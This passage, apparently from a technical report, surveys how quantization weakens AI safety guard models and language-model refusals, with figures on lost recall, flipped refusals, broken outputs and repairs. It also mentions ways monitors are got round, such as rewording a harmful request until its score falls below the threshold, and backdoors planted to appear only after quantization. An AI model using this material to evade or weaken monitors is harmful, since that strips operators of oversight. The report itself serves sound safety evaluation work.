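The last column can be calculated from the other two because the band holds 20% of the pictures. At 6 bits, nearly all flips were inside the band, where the original model's decisions were close, but at 3 bits most were outside it. A large margin therefore protects a decision well against mild rounding but much less against severe rounding.

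Accuracy is a poor indicator of how many decisions quantization changes. In a larger test on all of CIFAR-10, rounding to 6 bits lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points but changed 5.3% of all decisions and 24.5% of those in the band. A safety monitor may also receive more borderline inputs than a random sample contains, because someone who keeps rewording a harmful request until it passes will often end up with a score just below the threshold.

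Quantization-aware training doesn't necessarily preserve individual decisions either. When Kiselev retrained the small classifier with 4-bit weights and activations, 16.7% of its decisions differed from the original's. Such training can maintain or even raise accuracy, but a team that had reviewed the original model's decisions one by one would have to review the retrained model's decisions too.

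### Four image classifiers in 8 bits

In *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models*, Kotla and Gomez (2026) studied classifiers that decide whether a lump or calcium deposit in a mammogram is malignant. This task is more like a safety monitor's than CIFAR-10 classification is, because CIFAR-10 has no harmful class. Kotla and Gomez trained four network designs three times each and converted the weights and activations to 8-bit integers. They fixed the activation ranges in advance, using 500 calibration images.

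Besides accuracy and AUROC, they report F1, a common measure for detectors that ignores correctly dismissed inputs:

F1 = 2 × catches / (2 × catches + false alarms + misses)

| Network | Accuracy, fp32 → int8 | AUROC, fp32 → int8 | F1, fp32 → int8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.0% → 66.5% | 0.800 → 0.751 | 66.9% → 63.0% |
| VGG-16-BN | 72.4% → 70.3% | 0.784 → 0.768 | 65.7% → 62.2% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 69.5% → 68.5% | 0.784 → 0.721 | 65.1% → 51.5% |
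| ViT-B/16 | 71.7% → 65.3% | 0.772 → 0.732 | 61.3% → 23.7% |

Conversion affected Wide ResNet-50's accuracy the least, but the converted model found roughly 40% fewer malignant cases. This estimate comes from accuracy and F1, which together determine how many malignant cases a model found. If E is the share of images the model got wrong, the share it correctly flagged as malignant is F1 × E / (2 × (1 − F1)). For Wide ResNet-50, this is about 28% of all images before conversion and 17% after. Accuracy barely changed because the drop in false alarms nearly offset the rise in missed cases. The estimate is rough, since it uses averages over three training runs and F1 varied a lot between them.

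Kotla and Gomez suggest recalibrating the two networks whose F1 fell most. A new threshold would recover some of the missed cases, but it would not fix the worse ranking reflected in the lower AUROC.

The original and int8 versions gave very different probabilities on some images, about 11% of the total for ResNet-50. On those images, the original was right 70% of the time and the int8 version 31%. For ViT-B/16, the figures were 75% and 26%. Most of the changes in correctness were new mistakes, whereas the jitter Khatri measured in activation probes was nearly symmetric.

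Kiselev's small classifier changed only 0.8% of its decisions at 8 bits. The two studies differ in task, network and treatment of activations, so they can't show which of these caused the different results. They do show that knowing a classifier is 8-bit isn't enough to predict how much quantization will degrade it. Even the same int8 classifier can behave differently on two processors.

### How a guard model's first word becomes a score

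A guard model is usually a language model that outputs its verdict as text. Given a conversation, Llama Guard 3 outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by codes for the kinds of harm it detected. Meta's model card, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, describes using the probability that the first token is "unsafe" as a score and comparing it with a threshold.

If z_u and z_s are the logits of "unsafe" and "safe", and all other tokens are so unlikely that they can be ignored, the score is

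p = 1 / (1 + e^−(z_u − z_s))

The score therefore depends only on the gap between two logits. Having the model write the more likely word is equivalent to using a threshold of 0.5, or a gap of 0. A threshold of 0.9 requires a gap of ln 9, or about 2.20. If conversion narrows the gap from 2.4 to 2.1, the score falls from 0.917 to 0.891. An alarm set at 0.9 no longer fires, but the model still writes "unsafe", so a test that checks only the written label would miss the change.

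The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guard models from Alibaba's Qwen team that use three labels: "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe". One variant writes its label as text. The other adds a small classification layer that scores the conversation at every token, so the monitor can interrupt an answer midway.

The rule that turns these labels into a verdict can affect a guard model's results far more than the number of bits. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guard models on 79,331 text samples. Counting Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe instead of safe raised its recall from 47% to 84%. The paper's figures imply that its false-positive rate also rose, from about 7% to 46%. Two versions of a guard model are comparable only if the tester applies the same rule to both.

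### Guard models before and after conversion

Meta made the clearest direct comparison, testing Llama Guard 3 8B in 16-bit floating point and in int8. It measured prompt classification and response classification separately.

| Input | Recall, 16-bit → int8 | False-positive rate, 16-bit → int8 | F1, 16-bit → int8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, English | 94.3% → 93.9% | 5.7% → 4.5% | 0.947 → 0.950 |
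| Prompts, multilingual | 89.9% → 89.2% | 5.4% → 5.1% | 0.900 → 0.899 |
| Prompts, tool use | 95.8% → 94.6% | 12.6% → 13.4% | 0.920 → 0.909 |
| Responses, English | 93.1% → 92.5% | 4.0% → 4.0% | 0.939 → 0.936 |
| Responses, multilingual | 80.5% → 78.5% | 3.3% → 3.1% | 0.862 → 0.851 |
| Responses, tool use | 88.4% → 86.5% | 17.6% → 15.5% | 0.825 → 0.827 |

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the wider model family, repeats the figures for responses and calls the impact negligible. That is fair for F1, which never changes by more than about 0.01, but recall falls in all six rows. If the rows were independent and recall were equally likely to rise or fall in each, it would fall in all six once in 64 times. However, the rows are not independent because they all test the same model.

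In four of the six rows, the false-positive rate falls along with recall, as it would if conversion had lowered the scores while the threshold stayed the same. A slightly lower threshold might recover the lost recall in those rows. For prompts involving tools, such as web searches, both error rates rose, so a shift in scores alone can't explain the change. The classifier missed 5.4% of harmful prompts in that row, up from 4.2%, a 29% increase.

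The software company Red Hat has published two quantized versions of a newer model, Llama Guard 4 12B. The 4-bit version, made with GPTQ, quantizes only the weights. The 8-bit version also quantizes the activations, using a new scale for each token. Red Hat tested both versions and the original on 39 datasets from GuardBench, a collection of tests for guard models.

| | Original | 8-bit | 4-bit |
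|---|---|---|---|
| Mean F1 | 0.671 | 0.669 | 0.665 |
| Mean recall | 0.571 | 0.568 | 0.563 |
| Datasets on which recall fell | – | 22 | 28 |
| Datasets on which recall rose | – | 10 | 8 |

The average loss is small but uneven. On a dataset of stereotyped statements, recall fell from 41.9% to 37.0% in the 4-bit version, while the 8-bit version reached 42.4%. A team that used the guard mainly against such statements would catch about one-eighth fewer of them with the 4-bit version, and couldn't see this from the average loss.

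The mean F1 is also a weak measure of performance on harmless inputs. On more than half of the 39 datasets, F1 equals 2 × recall / (1 + recall) to within rounding, which is its value when there are no false alarms. F1 always takes that value on a dataset with only harmful prompts, where it depends only on recall. Red Hat gives no false-positive rates. NVIDIA reproduces Meta's own results for the unquantized model, with recall between 41% and 69% and false-positive rates between 3% and 11% on four in-house tests, but those tests used different data, so their results can't replace the missing rates.

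The third comparison comes from İSKİ, Istanbul's water and sewerage authority. Its *Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B* describes an attempt to fit the streaming version of Qwen3Guard onto the same graphics card as a main language model. İSKİ tried two 4-bit formats, fp4 and nf4, which space their 16 values differently. On 200 labelled conversations, 126 of them harmful, the fp4 version caught 99 of the harmful ones (78.6% recall) and the bf16 original caught 97 (77.0%). İSKİ rightly treats the difference as noise.

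The team also wrote 24 scenarios in English and Turkish. The fp4 version gave the same label as the original on 23 of them (96%), and the nf4 version on 22 (92%). All three nf4 configurations that İSKİ tried downgraded a Turkish jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training) from "unsafe" to "controversial". A monitor would still have stopped the prompt if it blocked "controversial" content as well as "unsafe" content.

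The evidence is thin for such a widely used kind of monitor. Meta, Red Hat and İSKİ each tested their own published conversions. Meta and Red Hat don't report how many verdicts changed, and İSKİ counts changed labels on only 24 scenarios. None of the three compares recall at the same false-positive rate, which would show whether a converted guard is worse at distinguishing unsafe content from safe content or just flags less often.

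### A phone-sized guard model

Meta has also built a guard model for phones. Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, started from a language model with about a billion parameters and compressed it in several ways:

- They pruned it, removing 4 of its 16 blocks and narrowing the layers inside the rest.
- They used quantization-aware training with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations.
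- They cut the output layer from about 128,000 possible tokens to the 20 that a verdict needs.
- They used distillation, which trains a small model to imitate the output probabilities of a larger one, here an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard.

The quantized model takes up 440 MB, compared with 2.8 GB for the ordinary Llama Guard 3-1B, and generates at least 30 tokens per second on an Android phone.

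| Language | F1, ordinary 1B → compressed | False-positive rate, ordinary 1B → compressed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.899 → 0.904 | 9.0% → 8.4% |
| French | 0.939 → 0.873 | 1.2% → 7.2% |
| German | 0.851 → 0.847 | 6.0% → 13.5% |
| Italian | 0.897 → 0.897 | 11.1% → 11.1% |
| Spanish | 0.840 → 0.855 | 8.4% → 8.4% |
| Portuguese | 0.798 → 0.844 | 10.8% → 11.2% |
| Hindi | 0.815 → 0.782 | 8.8% → 10.4% |
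| Vietnamese | 0.819 → 0.825 | 9.9% → 13.0% |
| Indonesian | 0.875 → 0.833 | 8.3% → 12.1% |

In Fedorov and colleagues' figures, the compressed model's false-positive rate is no lower than the original's in any of the eight languages other than English, and in French it is six times as high. Yet they describe the compressed model as better on both F1 and false-positive rate in English and in five of those eight languages. The much larger Llama Guard 3-8B does better than both small models in English, with an F1 of 0.939 and a false-positive rate of 4.0%.

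These results don't isolate the effect of 4-bit weights, because the two small models also differ in depth, width, output layer and training. Distillation raised F1 by 1.3 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, which is more than the compressed model's 0.5-point lead in English, so better training may be offsetting a loss from rounding or pruning. The French result could equally come from any of the changes. Isolating the effect of 4-bit weights would require testing the pruned and distilled model with both 16-bit and 4-bit weights.

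### What an average F1 hides at a strict threshold

Guard models usually receive far more harmless prompts than harmful ones. If a service receives a million harmless prompts a day, a 4% false-positive rate means 40,000 false alarms, so its operators may set a much higher threshold for flagging prompts than the developers used in their tests. Quantization can greatly reduce recall at that threshold even if the published F1 hardly changed.

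Suppose a classifier is given equal numbers of harmless and harmful inputs. Scores for the harmless inputs are normally distributed around 0, and scores for the harmful ones around 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. Quantization lowers every score by 0.2.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (balanced) | 93.3% → 90.3% | 6.7% → 4.5% | 0.933 → 0.927 |
| 3.09 (strict) | 46.4% → 38.6% | 0.10% → 0.05% | 0.633 → 0.557 |

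At the balanced threshold, F1 falls by only 0.006, about as much as Red Hat's mean F1 did at 4 bits. But the same shift lowers the strict monitor's recall by almost eight points. The loss in recall is roughly the shift multiplied by the density of harmful scores at the threshold. A balanced threshold lies between the two groups, where there are few scores, while a strict one can lie where harmful scores are dense. Because this is a pure shift, lowering each threshold by the same 0.2 would restore the original results.

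F1 can also stay level when fewer catches are offset by fewer false alarms. On Toxic Chat, one of the GuardBench datasets, the 4-bit Llama Guard 4 has the same F1 as the original, 0.433, although recall fell from 51.9% to 50.8%. For F1 to stay the same, false alarms must have fallen by roughly 5%.

A conversion can also appear to improve recall when it has only made the classifier flag more conversations, including harmless ones. İSKİ shows how easily recall changes with the decision rule. Under the default rule, which picks the most probable label, the fp4 version caught 79.7% of 571 harmful conversations and flagged 10.3% of 429 harmless ones. Adding the probabilities of "unsafe" and "controversial" and setting the threshold at 0.30 raised recall to 86.3% and the false-positive rate to 19.3%. With the same weights, recall rose by nearly seven points, far more than any of the guard-model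 conversions above gained or lost on average.

A good ranking does not guarantee good verdicts. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compared full guard models and found that Qwen3Guard was the best on average at ranking harmful inputs above harmless ones, but had a lower F1 than a competitor on two sets of prompts. A fair test of a conversion sets a separate threshold for each version so that both have the same false-positive rate, then compares their recall.

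### Faults that look like rounding errors

A converted guard can also fail for reasons unrelated to the number of bits. Before the model processes a conversation, a chat template wraps it in the fixed wording and markers that the model saw in training, and a tokenizer splits the text into numbered tokens. If either is wrong, the model receives input it was never trained to judge, even if the conversion preserved the network perfectly.

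Such mistakes are easy to make. Red Hat AI's conversion script saves the 4-bit weights, then prints a reminder to copy the tokenizer and other files by hand. İSKİ warns users not to pass the main model's token numbers to Qwen3Guard, which has its own tokenizer and may use the same number for a different word. Newer versions of the surrounding software can also break a working guard.

An incorrect prompt format may explain the most negative result on quantized guards. In *Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications*, Shahin and Alsmadi (2026) sent 100 attack prompts to ten models. Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 33 of them, and its int8 version flagged 28. Shahin and Alsmadi conclude from this drop that quantization seems a poor strategy for security.

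But they asked every model the same generic question, whether the prompt was safe. The 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard flagged 76 prompts, more than twice as many as the 8-billion-parameter model, whereas the larger model was clearly better in the English tests by Fedorov and colleagues. The larger model's reported memory use of 4.89 GB is also odd, because 8 billion weights should need about 16 GB at 16 bits each. With only 100 prompts and no harmless ones, a difference of five flags is weak evidence about rounding.

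Quantization sometimes breaks a model's output altogether. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) compares five quantization methods on Gemma-7B, a general language model from Google. With SmoothQuant, which shifts the difficulty of quantizing large activations to the weights, 99.8% of the model's answers to a set of harmful prompts were invalid. With the other four methods, at most 0.2% were. Two of those four also use 8 bits, so the failure came from the combination of SmoothQuant and Gemma-7B rather than from 8-bit storage itself.

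The code around a monitor determines how invalid output is handled. Mozilla.ai's guide to its *Llama Guard* wrapper describes a rule that marks a conversation as invalid if the generated text contains "unsafe" and as valid otherwise. If a faulty conversion made the guard generate gibberish, this rule would allow every conversation, just as "block if s > t" allows any input whose score is NaN. On traffic that is 99% harmless, the broken monitor would still have an accuracy of 99%. The safe rule allows a conversation only if the output is exactly "safe".

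Testers should count unreadable outputs separately from wrong verdicts. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), most of a 2-bit model's drop in accuracy on a multiple-choice test came from answers that the software could not parse. The 4-bit and 8-bit versions gave readable answers about equally often, and were right on 56.2% and 57.5% of them.

Rare corruption is harder to find because benchmarks can miss it. When Meta ran its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in 8-bit floating point, unusual tokens such as dates sometimes produced outlier activations. The large scaling factors these required occasionally garbled a response, although benchmark results remained strong. Meta capped the scaling factors, then checked the conversion by generating 100,000 responses in both the original and 8-bit formats and comparing the quality scores a separate model gave them.

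A developer can tell the two kinds of fault apart by feeding the same token IDs to the original and converted guards and comparing their logits for "safe" and "unsafe". If the logits agree closely but the deployed monitors give very different verdicts, the fault is in the tokenizer, the template or the code that reads the answer. If the logits differ, the fault is in the converted weights or the software that runs them.

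## Does a quantized language model still refuse harmful requests?

A quantized model usually still refuses harmful requests at 8 bits, and often at 4 bits, but some small models lose most of their refusals at 4 bits while their general quality scores hardly change. Refusal is a safety check built into the model, so it needs no second model or extra memory, and on a phone or laptop it may be the only check on a harmful request. If quantization lowers a guard model's scores, its operator can lower the threshold to compensate, but refusal is harder to correct because it has no threshold to adjust.

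A test that uses greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, can miss a weakening of refusal that matters in a product that samples tokens at random according to their probabilities. Suppose only two openings are plausible, and the opening of a refusal leads the opening of an answer by 2 logits. The model always refuses under greedy decoding, but with sampling it answers with probability 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%. If quantization narrows the lead to 1 logit, the model still always refuses under greedy decoding, but with sampling it answers about 27% of the time.

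### Telling a refusal from an answer

Researchers send a model a set of harmful requests and count either the refusals or the harmful answers. The share of requests that produce a harmful answer is the attack success rate. Most studies use keyword matching or a judge model to label thousands of answers.

Keyword matching looks for stock phrases such as "I cannot". It takes little compute and is consistent, but it depends on how the model words its refusals. Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, tested a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B whose developers had trained it to offer safe alternatives instead of flat refusals. Its answers open by saying that the request is illegal. The keyword test did not recognise this opening and gave the model a refusal rate of 0%. Keyword matching also wrongly counts an answer as a refusal when the model apologises and then gives the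 instructions anyway.

A judge model reads the whole answer, so it can avoid both mistakes, but it makes others. The judge that Prosvirnin and colleagues used rated 34.5% of the same model's answers as harmful, compared with 4.8% for the ordinary Qwen3-4B. The team thinks the judge misclassified long, safe alternatives as harmful instructions. Judges can also misclassify broken output. SmoothQuant made Gemma-7B produce almost nothing but invalid answers, yet two judges in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* counted 100% of them as successful attacks.

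The method used to label refusals can affect the measured refusal rate far more than quantization does. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026), keyword matching and a judge model gave refusal rates 65 percentage points apart for one 4-bit version of Mistral-7B. Based on the judge model's labels, conversion to that format changed no model's refusal rate by more than 2.7 points.

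### Stable quality, fewer refusals

Some teams test a quantized model's safety only if its general quality looks doubtful. Kadadekar, an independent researcher, tested this shortcut on 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. Each combination received 735 prompts for ordinary tasks, such as summarising and coding, and 468 safety prompts, which included harmful requests, jailbreaks and tests of truthfulness and bias. The main quality measures, such as BERTScore, compare the model's text with a reference answer.

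Kadadekar uses the term "hidden danger" for a converted model whose quality improved or fell by at most 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10. Nine of the 45 converted versions met this definition:

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
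| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GGUF Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GGUF Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Seven of the nine versions use AWQ or GPTQ, although the study contains only 11 such versions. A tenth version, Mistral-7B in Q2_K, just missed the quality limit, and its refusal rate fell by 11.4 points. Choosing a different quality measure would not make the shortcut reliable either, because for each of the 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others.

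The drops in the table apparently come from keyword matching, since the judge model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, found smaller drops. In the GGUF names below, the digit is roughly the number of bits per weight.

| Format | Converted versions | Largest change in judged refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GGUF Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 |
| GGUF Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 |
| GGUF Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 |
| GGUF Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 |
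| GGUF Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 |
| GGUF Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 |
| AWQ (4-bit) | 5 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ (4-bit) | 6 | 51.4 |

By this judge's labels, Llama-3.2-1B in Q3_K_S would miss the 10-point limit. However, Kadadekar reports that using a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, left all ten classifications unchanged. The two judges agreed on 89.9% of 11,470 answers.

The number of bits cannot explain why AWQ and GPTQ did so much worse than Q4_K_M, since all three use about 4 bits. The methods round differently, but they also ran in different software. The GGUF models, including Q4_K_M, ran in Ollama, which is built on llama.cpp, while AWQ and GPTQ ran in two other libraries. A difference in the chat template could reduce refusals, and it could also explain why BERTScore rose by 8 points when quantization removed three-quarters of the 1-billion-parameter Llama's bits. Running every format in the same software, with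 identical token IDs, would separate the effect of rounding from the effect of the software and template.

Whether quality "held" also depends on how a team measures it. Lee, Park and colleagues found in *Exploring the Trade-Offs* that 4-bit GPTQ cut Llama-3.2-1B's scores from 33.4% to 8.0% on school mathematics and from 41.6% to 25.6% on following instructions. A mathematics test would have exposed a problem that BERTScore missed. But Llama-3.2-3B lost only 4.3 and 0.8 points on the same two tests, while its refusal rate fell by 21 points in Kadadekar's study. The two studies used different GPTQ software, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that better tests of quality would catch only some of the dangerous conversions.

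Kadadekar worked alone, used no human raters and tested no model above the 7-billion-parameter class. The results are good evidence that teams can't skip safety tests on quantized models, but they are a weak basis for estimating how many refusals a larger model would lose.

### A screen based on the wording of refusals

Models often refuse with the same few opening phrases. In the versions that lost many refusals, the remaining ones tended to have more varied openings and to run longer. Kadadekar turned this pattern into a score, the Refusal Template Stability Index, which compares four features before and after conversion:

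- the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening
- the number of different openings, relative to the number of refusals
- the entropy of the openings, which measures how evenly the refusals are spread among them
- the average length of a refusal

The size of each change, scaled to run from 0 to 1 across the study, gives a value f. The index is

w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + w₄f₄

where a feature has a larger weight w if it tracked the loss of refusals more closely. In the GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B, the most common opening's share fell by 33.5 points, the share of different openings rose by 40.5 points, and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. Its index was 0.43, in the high-risk band.

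With a cutoff of 0.10, the index flagged 22 of the 45 converted versions for full safety testing, including all nine hidden-danger versions and the near miss. The best single feature, the share of different openings, found nine of those ten. The index's result stayed the same when Kadadekar left out each version in turn and recalculated the weights. But with only ten cases, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate reaches down to 72%.

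The screen's features, weights, scales and cutoffs all come from the same 45 versions, so it needs recalibration for other settings. Another model's stock phrase may change without the model refusing any less. Kadadekar advises recalibrating for a different family of judge, for models with 13 billion parameters or more, and for multi-turn or non-English prompts.

The index doesn't work for a model that has stopped refusing altogether, because such a model has no refusals whose wording could change. When Kadadekar tried the index on published answers from two unrelated models, one of which never refused, the result was 0, nominally "low risk". As with NaN scores, a missing measurement should count as a failure. The screen also needs the model's answers to harmful requests, so it saves the work of judging those answers but not of generating them.

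### Refusals that survive, or increase

Other studies found much smaller losses in models of similar size. Prosvirnin and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to each model at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The 4-bit versions used nf4, a format that needs no calibration data.

| Model | Refusal rate, 16-bit → int8 → 4-bit | Harmful answers, 16-bit → int8 → 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 95.8% → 95.8% → 96.2% | 2.2% → 0.3% → 2.2% |
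| Qwen3-8B | 75.4% → 76.0% → 78.9% | 6.7% → 7.3% → 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.6% → 72.5% → 72.8% | 4.8% → 3.8% → 4.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.3% → 35.1% → 40.3% | 20.4% → 20.1% → 18.8% |

At 4 bits, all four models refused slightly more often than before quantization, and none gave more harmful answers. One percentage point is only about three requests, so the increases may be noise, but a loss as large as Llama-3.2-1B's would be obvious. The smallest Qwen model, with 1.7 billion parameters, showed no such loss, so small size alone doesn't make refusals collapse.

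*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024), an early study comparing ways of compressing language models, found that moderate quantization need not harm a model's safety. According to the literature review in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, the study found quantization generally safer than pruning, and 4-bit versions of Llama 2 kept or improved their fairness scores.

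*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, from January 2026, covers three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Quantizing them to 4 bits with AWQ or GPTQ raised the attack success rate on two sets of English requests by at most 3 percentage points, and sometimes lowered it. Safety losses were larger in other languages. The table shows the share of answers to harmful requests that a judge model rated safe, before and after GPTQ.

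| Model | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 92.9% → 93.4% | 50.9% → 43.9% | 57.1% → 55.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.3% → 78.7% | 15.2% → 6.9% | 31.9% → 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.1% → 87.0% | 81.3% → 74.5% | 81.4% → 72.3% |

After quantization, Llama-3.1-8B lost about half of its safe answers in Korean and Arabic but only one in eighteen in English, so testing the quantized model only in English would miss most of the damage. Multiple-choice safety questions are also no substitute for testing the model's answers to harmful requests. The GPTQ version's score on such questions fell from 76.5% to 34.7%, yet its attack success rate on one of the English sets rose by only 0.6 points.

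The results for Qwen2.5-7B agree with Kadadekar's. By elimination, Qwen2.5-7B appears to be the only one of Kadadekar's six models whose AWQ and GPTQ versions both passed. The studies may therefore disagree partly because of which models they tested, not just because of differences in scoring or software.

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of methods in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*. They used six quantization methods to produce 66 variants of four models, and tested them on four safety benchmarks. They also assembled 1,067 difficult questions and had people rate 4,268 answers from original and quantized models. Both post-training quantization and quantization-aware training could make a model less safe, and no method was best for every model, benchmark and number of bits. AWQ was among the better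 methods at 4 bits, although it caused some of the largest losses in Kadadekar's study.

### Damage from retraining

Some quantization methods also train the model, and this can do more harm than the rounding. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, tested three such methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat. AQLM fine-tunes a model after quantizing it, LLM-QAT retrains the whole model with simulated rounding, and QLoRA trains a small set of extra weights on top of the quantized ones. The original model's attack success rate was 0.3%. Even with ten harmless training examples, it rose sharply:

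| Method | Attack success rate at 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 17.1% | 18.5% |
| LLM-QAT | 15.1% | 16.9% |
| QLoRA | 41.7% | 42.3% |

Keeping twice as many bits lowered the rates by less than 2 points, so the training probably caused most of the damage. When the ten examples contained harmful requests and answers, the rates at 4 bits rose to between 71% and 85%. Teams should therefore check the data used in a conversion as carefully as any other training data.

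Chen and colleagues also report an attack success rate of 42.4% for a 4-bit AWQ version, which involves no fine-tuning. They tested it with sampling settings that make harmful answers more likely, so this result isn't comparable with the 0.3% rate. The original model's rate with such settings was already 29.8%, so quantization added about 13 points. The difference in settings also undermines their conclusion that quantization-aware training generally preserves safety better than post-training methods, since they used the harsher settings only for AWQ. Kharinaev and colleagues found the reverse, with QLoRA among the less safe methods.

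*Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that a quantized model loses its safety training more easily during later fine-tuning than a full-precision one, because rounding errors first alter the model and then distort how fine-tuning changes it. Someone who publishes a model can also plant harmful behaviour that appears only after quantization, so the quantized model needs testing even if the original passed.

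### Rounding the model's short-term memory

A model can stop refusing harmful requests even if its weights stay at 16 bits. As it writes, it stores two lists of numbers, keys and values, for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. In a long conversation, this key-value cache can take up more memory than anything else, so operators often quantize it. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) tested the effect of quantizing the cache on 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters.

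On 520 harmful requests, a 4-bit cache turned 0.8% of the original Llama-3.1-8B's refusals into compliance, compared with 15.2% for Mistral-7B and 90.3% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Gemma-2-9B lost almost none of its refusals at 3 bits but 91.8% at 2 bits. A larger model can tolerate fewer bits, but only within limits. Mistral-Small-24B was safe at 4 bits, while Qwen-2.5-72B lost 98.4% of its refusals at 2 bits.

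The usual quality check would have missed the problem in Mistral-7B, because perplexity rose by only 3%. Any quality test would have caught it in Qwen-2.5-7B, whose perplexity had already risen 1,803-fold at 6 bits. Standard settings can also reduce refusals. With an 8-bit floating-point cache in vLLM, a common program for serving language models, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 30.3% of its refusals in a format with two fraction bits and 7.1% in one with three. It lost only 0.2% with a simulated 8-bit integer cache.

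Counting flips, the individual requests that a model refuses before quantization but answers afterward, or the reverse, reveals losses that the overall refusal rate can hide. Suppose a model refuses 65 of 100 harmful requests, and after quantization it stops refusing 8 of them but starts refusing 19 others. Its refusal rate rises to 76%, so a team that looked only at the rate would conclude that the model had become safer, even though it now answers 8 harmful requests that it used to refuse. Some refusals also flip when only the batch size changes, so evaluators can run the original model twice and subtract the flips between those runs.

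More refusals can be a sign of damage. With a 2-bit cache, Yi-1.5-9B largely lost the ability to tell harmless requests from unsafe ones. It refused 85.2% of a set of harmless requests, up from 2.0%, and in the same test complied with 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had previously refused.

### Why refusals can fail before quality does

Quantization may disturb the parts of a network responsible for refusals more than the rest, but that can't explain why some models lost their refusals and others did not. Kadadekar looked for neurons, the network's individual computing units, whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. The top 5% in each layer examined had 1.39 times as much quantization error as the other neurons, a difference very unlikely to be chance. But this ratio was about the same in the dangerous versions as in the others.

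Quantization might also rotate the refusal direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues showed in 2024 that refusal in many models depends largely on a single direction in activation space. Moving an activation along this direction makes a refusal more or less likely. Prosvirnin and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-4B with this direction removed, and it gave harmful answers to 90.4% of requests, compared with 4.8% for the original.

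However, quantization hardly rotates the refusal direction. In every version Kadadekar examined, the cosine between the original and quantized directions stayed above 0.97, an angle of less than about 14 degrees. That includes the AWQ and GPTQ versions that lost most of their refusals.

These results are compatible because a cosine measures direction but not length. If quantization halved the distance between harmful and harmless prompts along the refusal direction, the cosine would still be 1, but the margin for refusing would shrink. Later layers might also respond less strongly to the same signal. Kadadekar suggests measuring the length next.

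Xu and colleagues offer an explanation based on the strength of the signal. Rounding noise spreads over all directions, while perplexity depends on the activations as a whole. If the directions that matter for refusal carry only a fraction α of the average energy per dimension, then

signal-to-noise ratio for refusal = α × overall signal-to-noise ratio

With α between 0.001 and 0.01, rounding could mask the refusal signal while barely changing perplexity. This would fit Mistral-7B's behaviour, but only if the signal is really that weak.

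Outliers can make the problem worse. Suppose one channel of the cache spans a range of 100 and a channel that matters for refusals spans only 2. If both share one 4-bit scale with 15 steps, each step is 6.7, and the whole refusal channel may round to a single value. With its own scale, its step would be 0.13. Xu and colleagues show that separate scales reduce the mean squared error in the refusal channels by a fraction

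1 − (average R²) / (R_max)²

where R is the range of a refusal channel and R_max is the largest range in the layer. In this example, the error falls by 99.96%. If the refusal channels are themselves the outliers, the fraction is close to 0 and separate scales don't help.

They tested this by quantizing the most sensitive layer of each model both ways. Separate scales prevented all the flips in Gemma-2-9B but only 54.5% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Unlike neuron error and the cosine, this measurement predicted which repair would work.

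### Repairing the refusals

Models fail for different reasons, so no single repair works for all of them. Xu and colleagues compared two repairs for the cache: keeping the first two layers at 16 bits, and giving each group of 64 channels its own scale. The figures are the shares of refusals that flipped.

| Model and cache | No repair | First two layers at 16 bits | Separate scales |
|---|---|---|---|
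| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | 15.2% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 2 bits | 92.0% | 79.2% | 2.7% |

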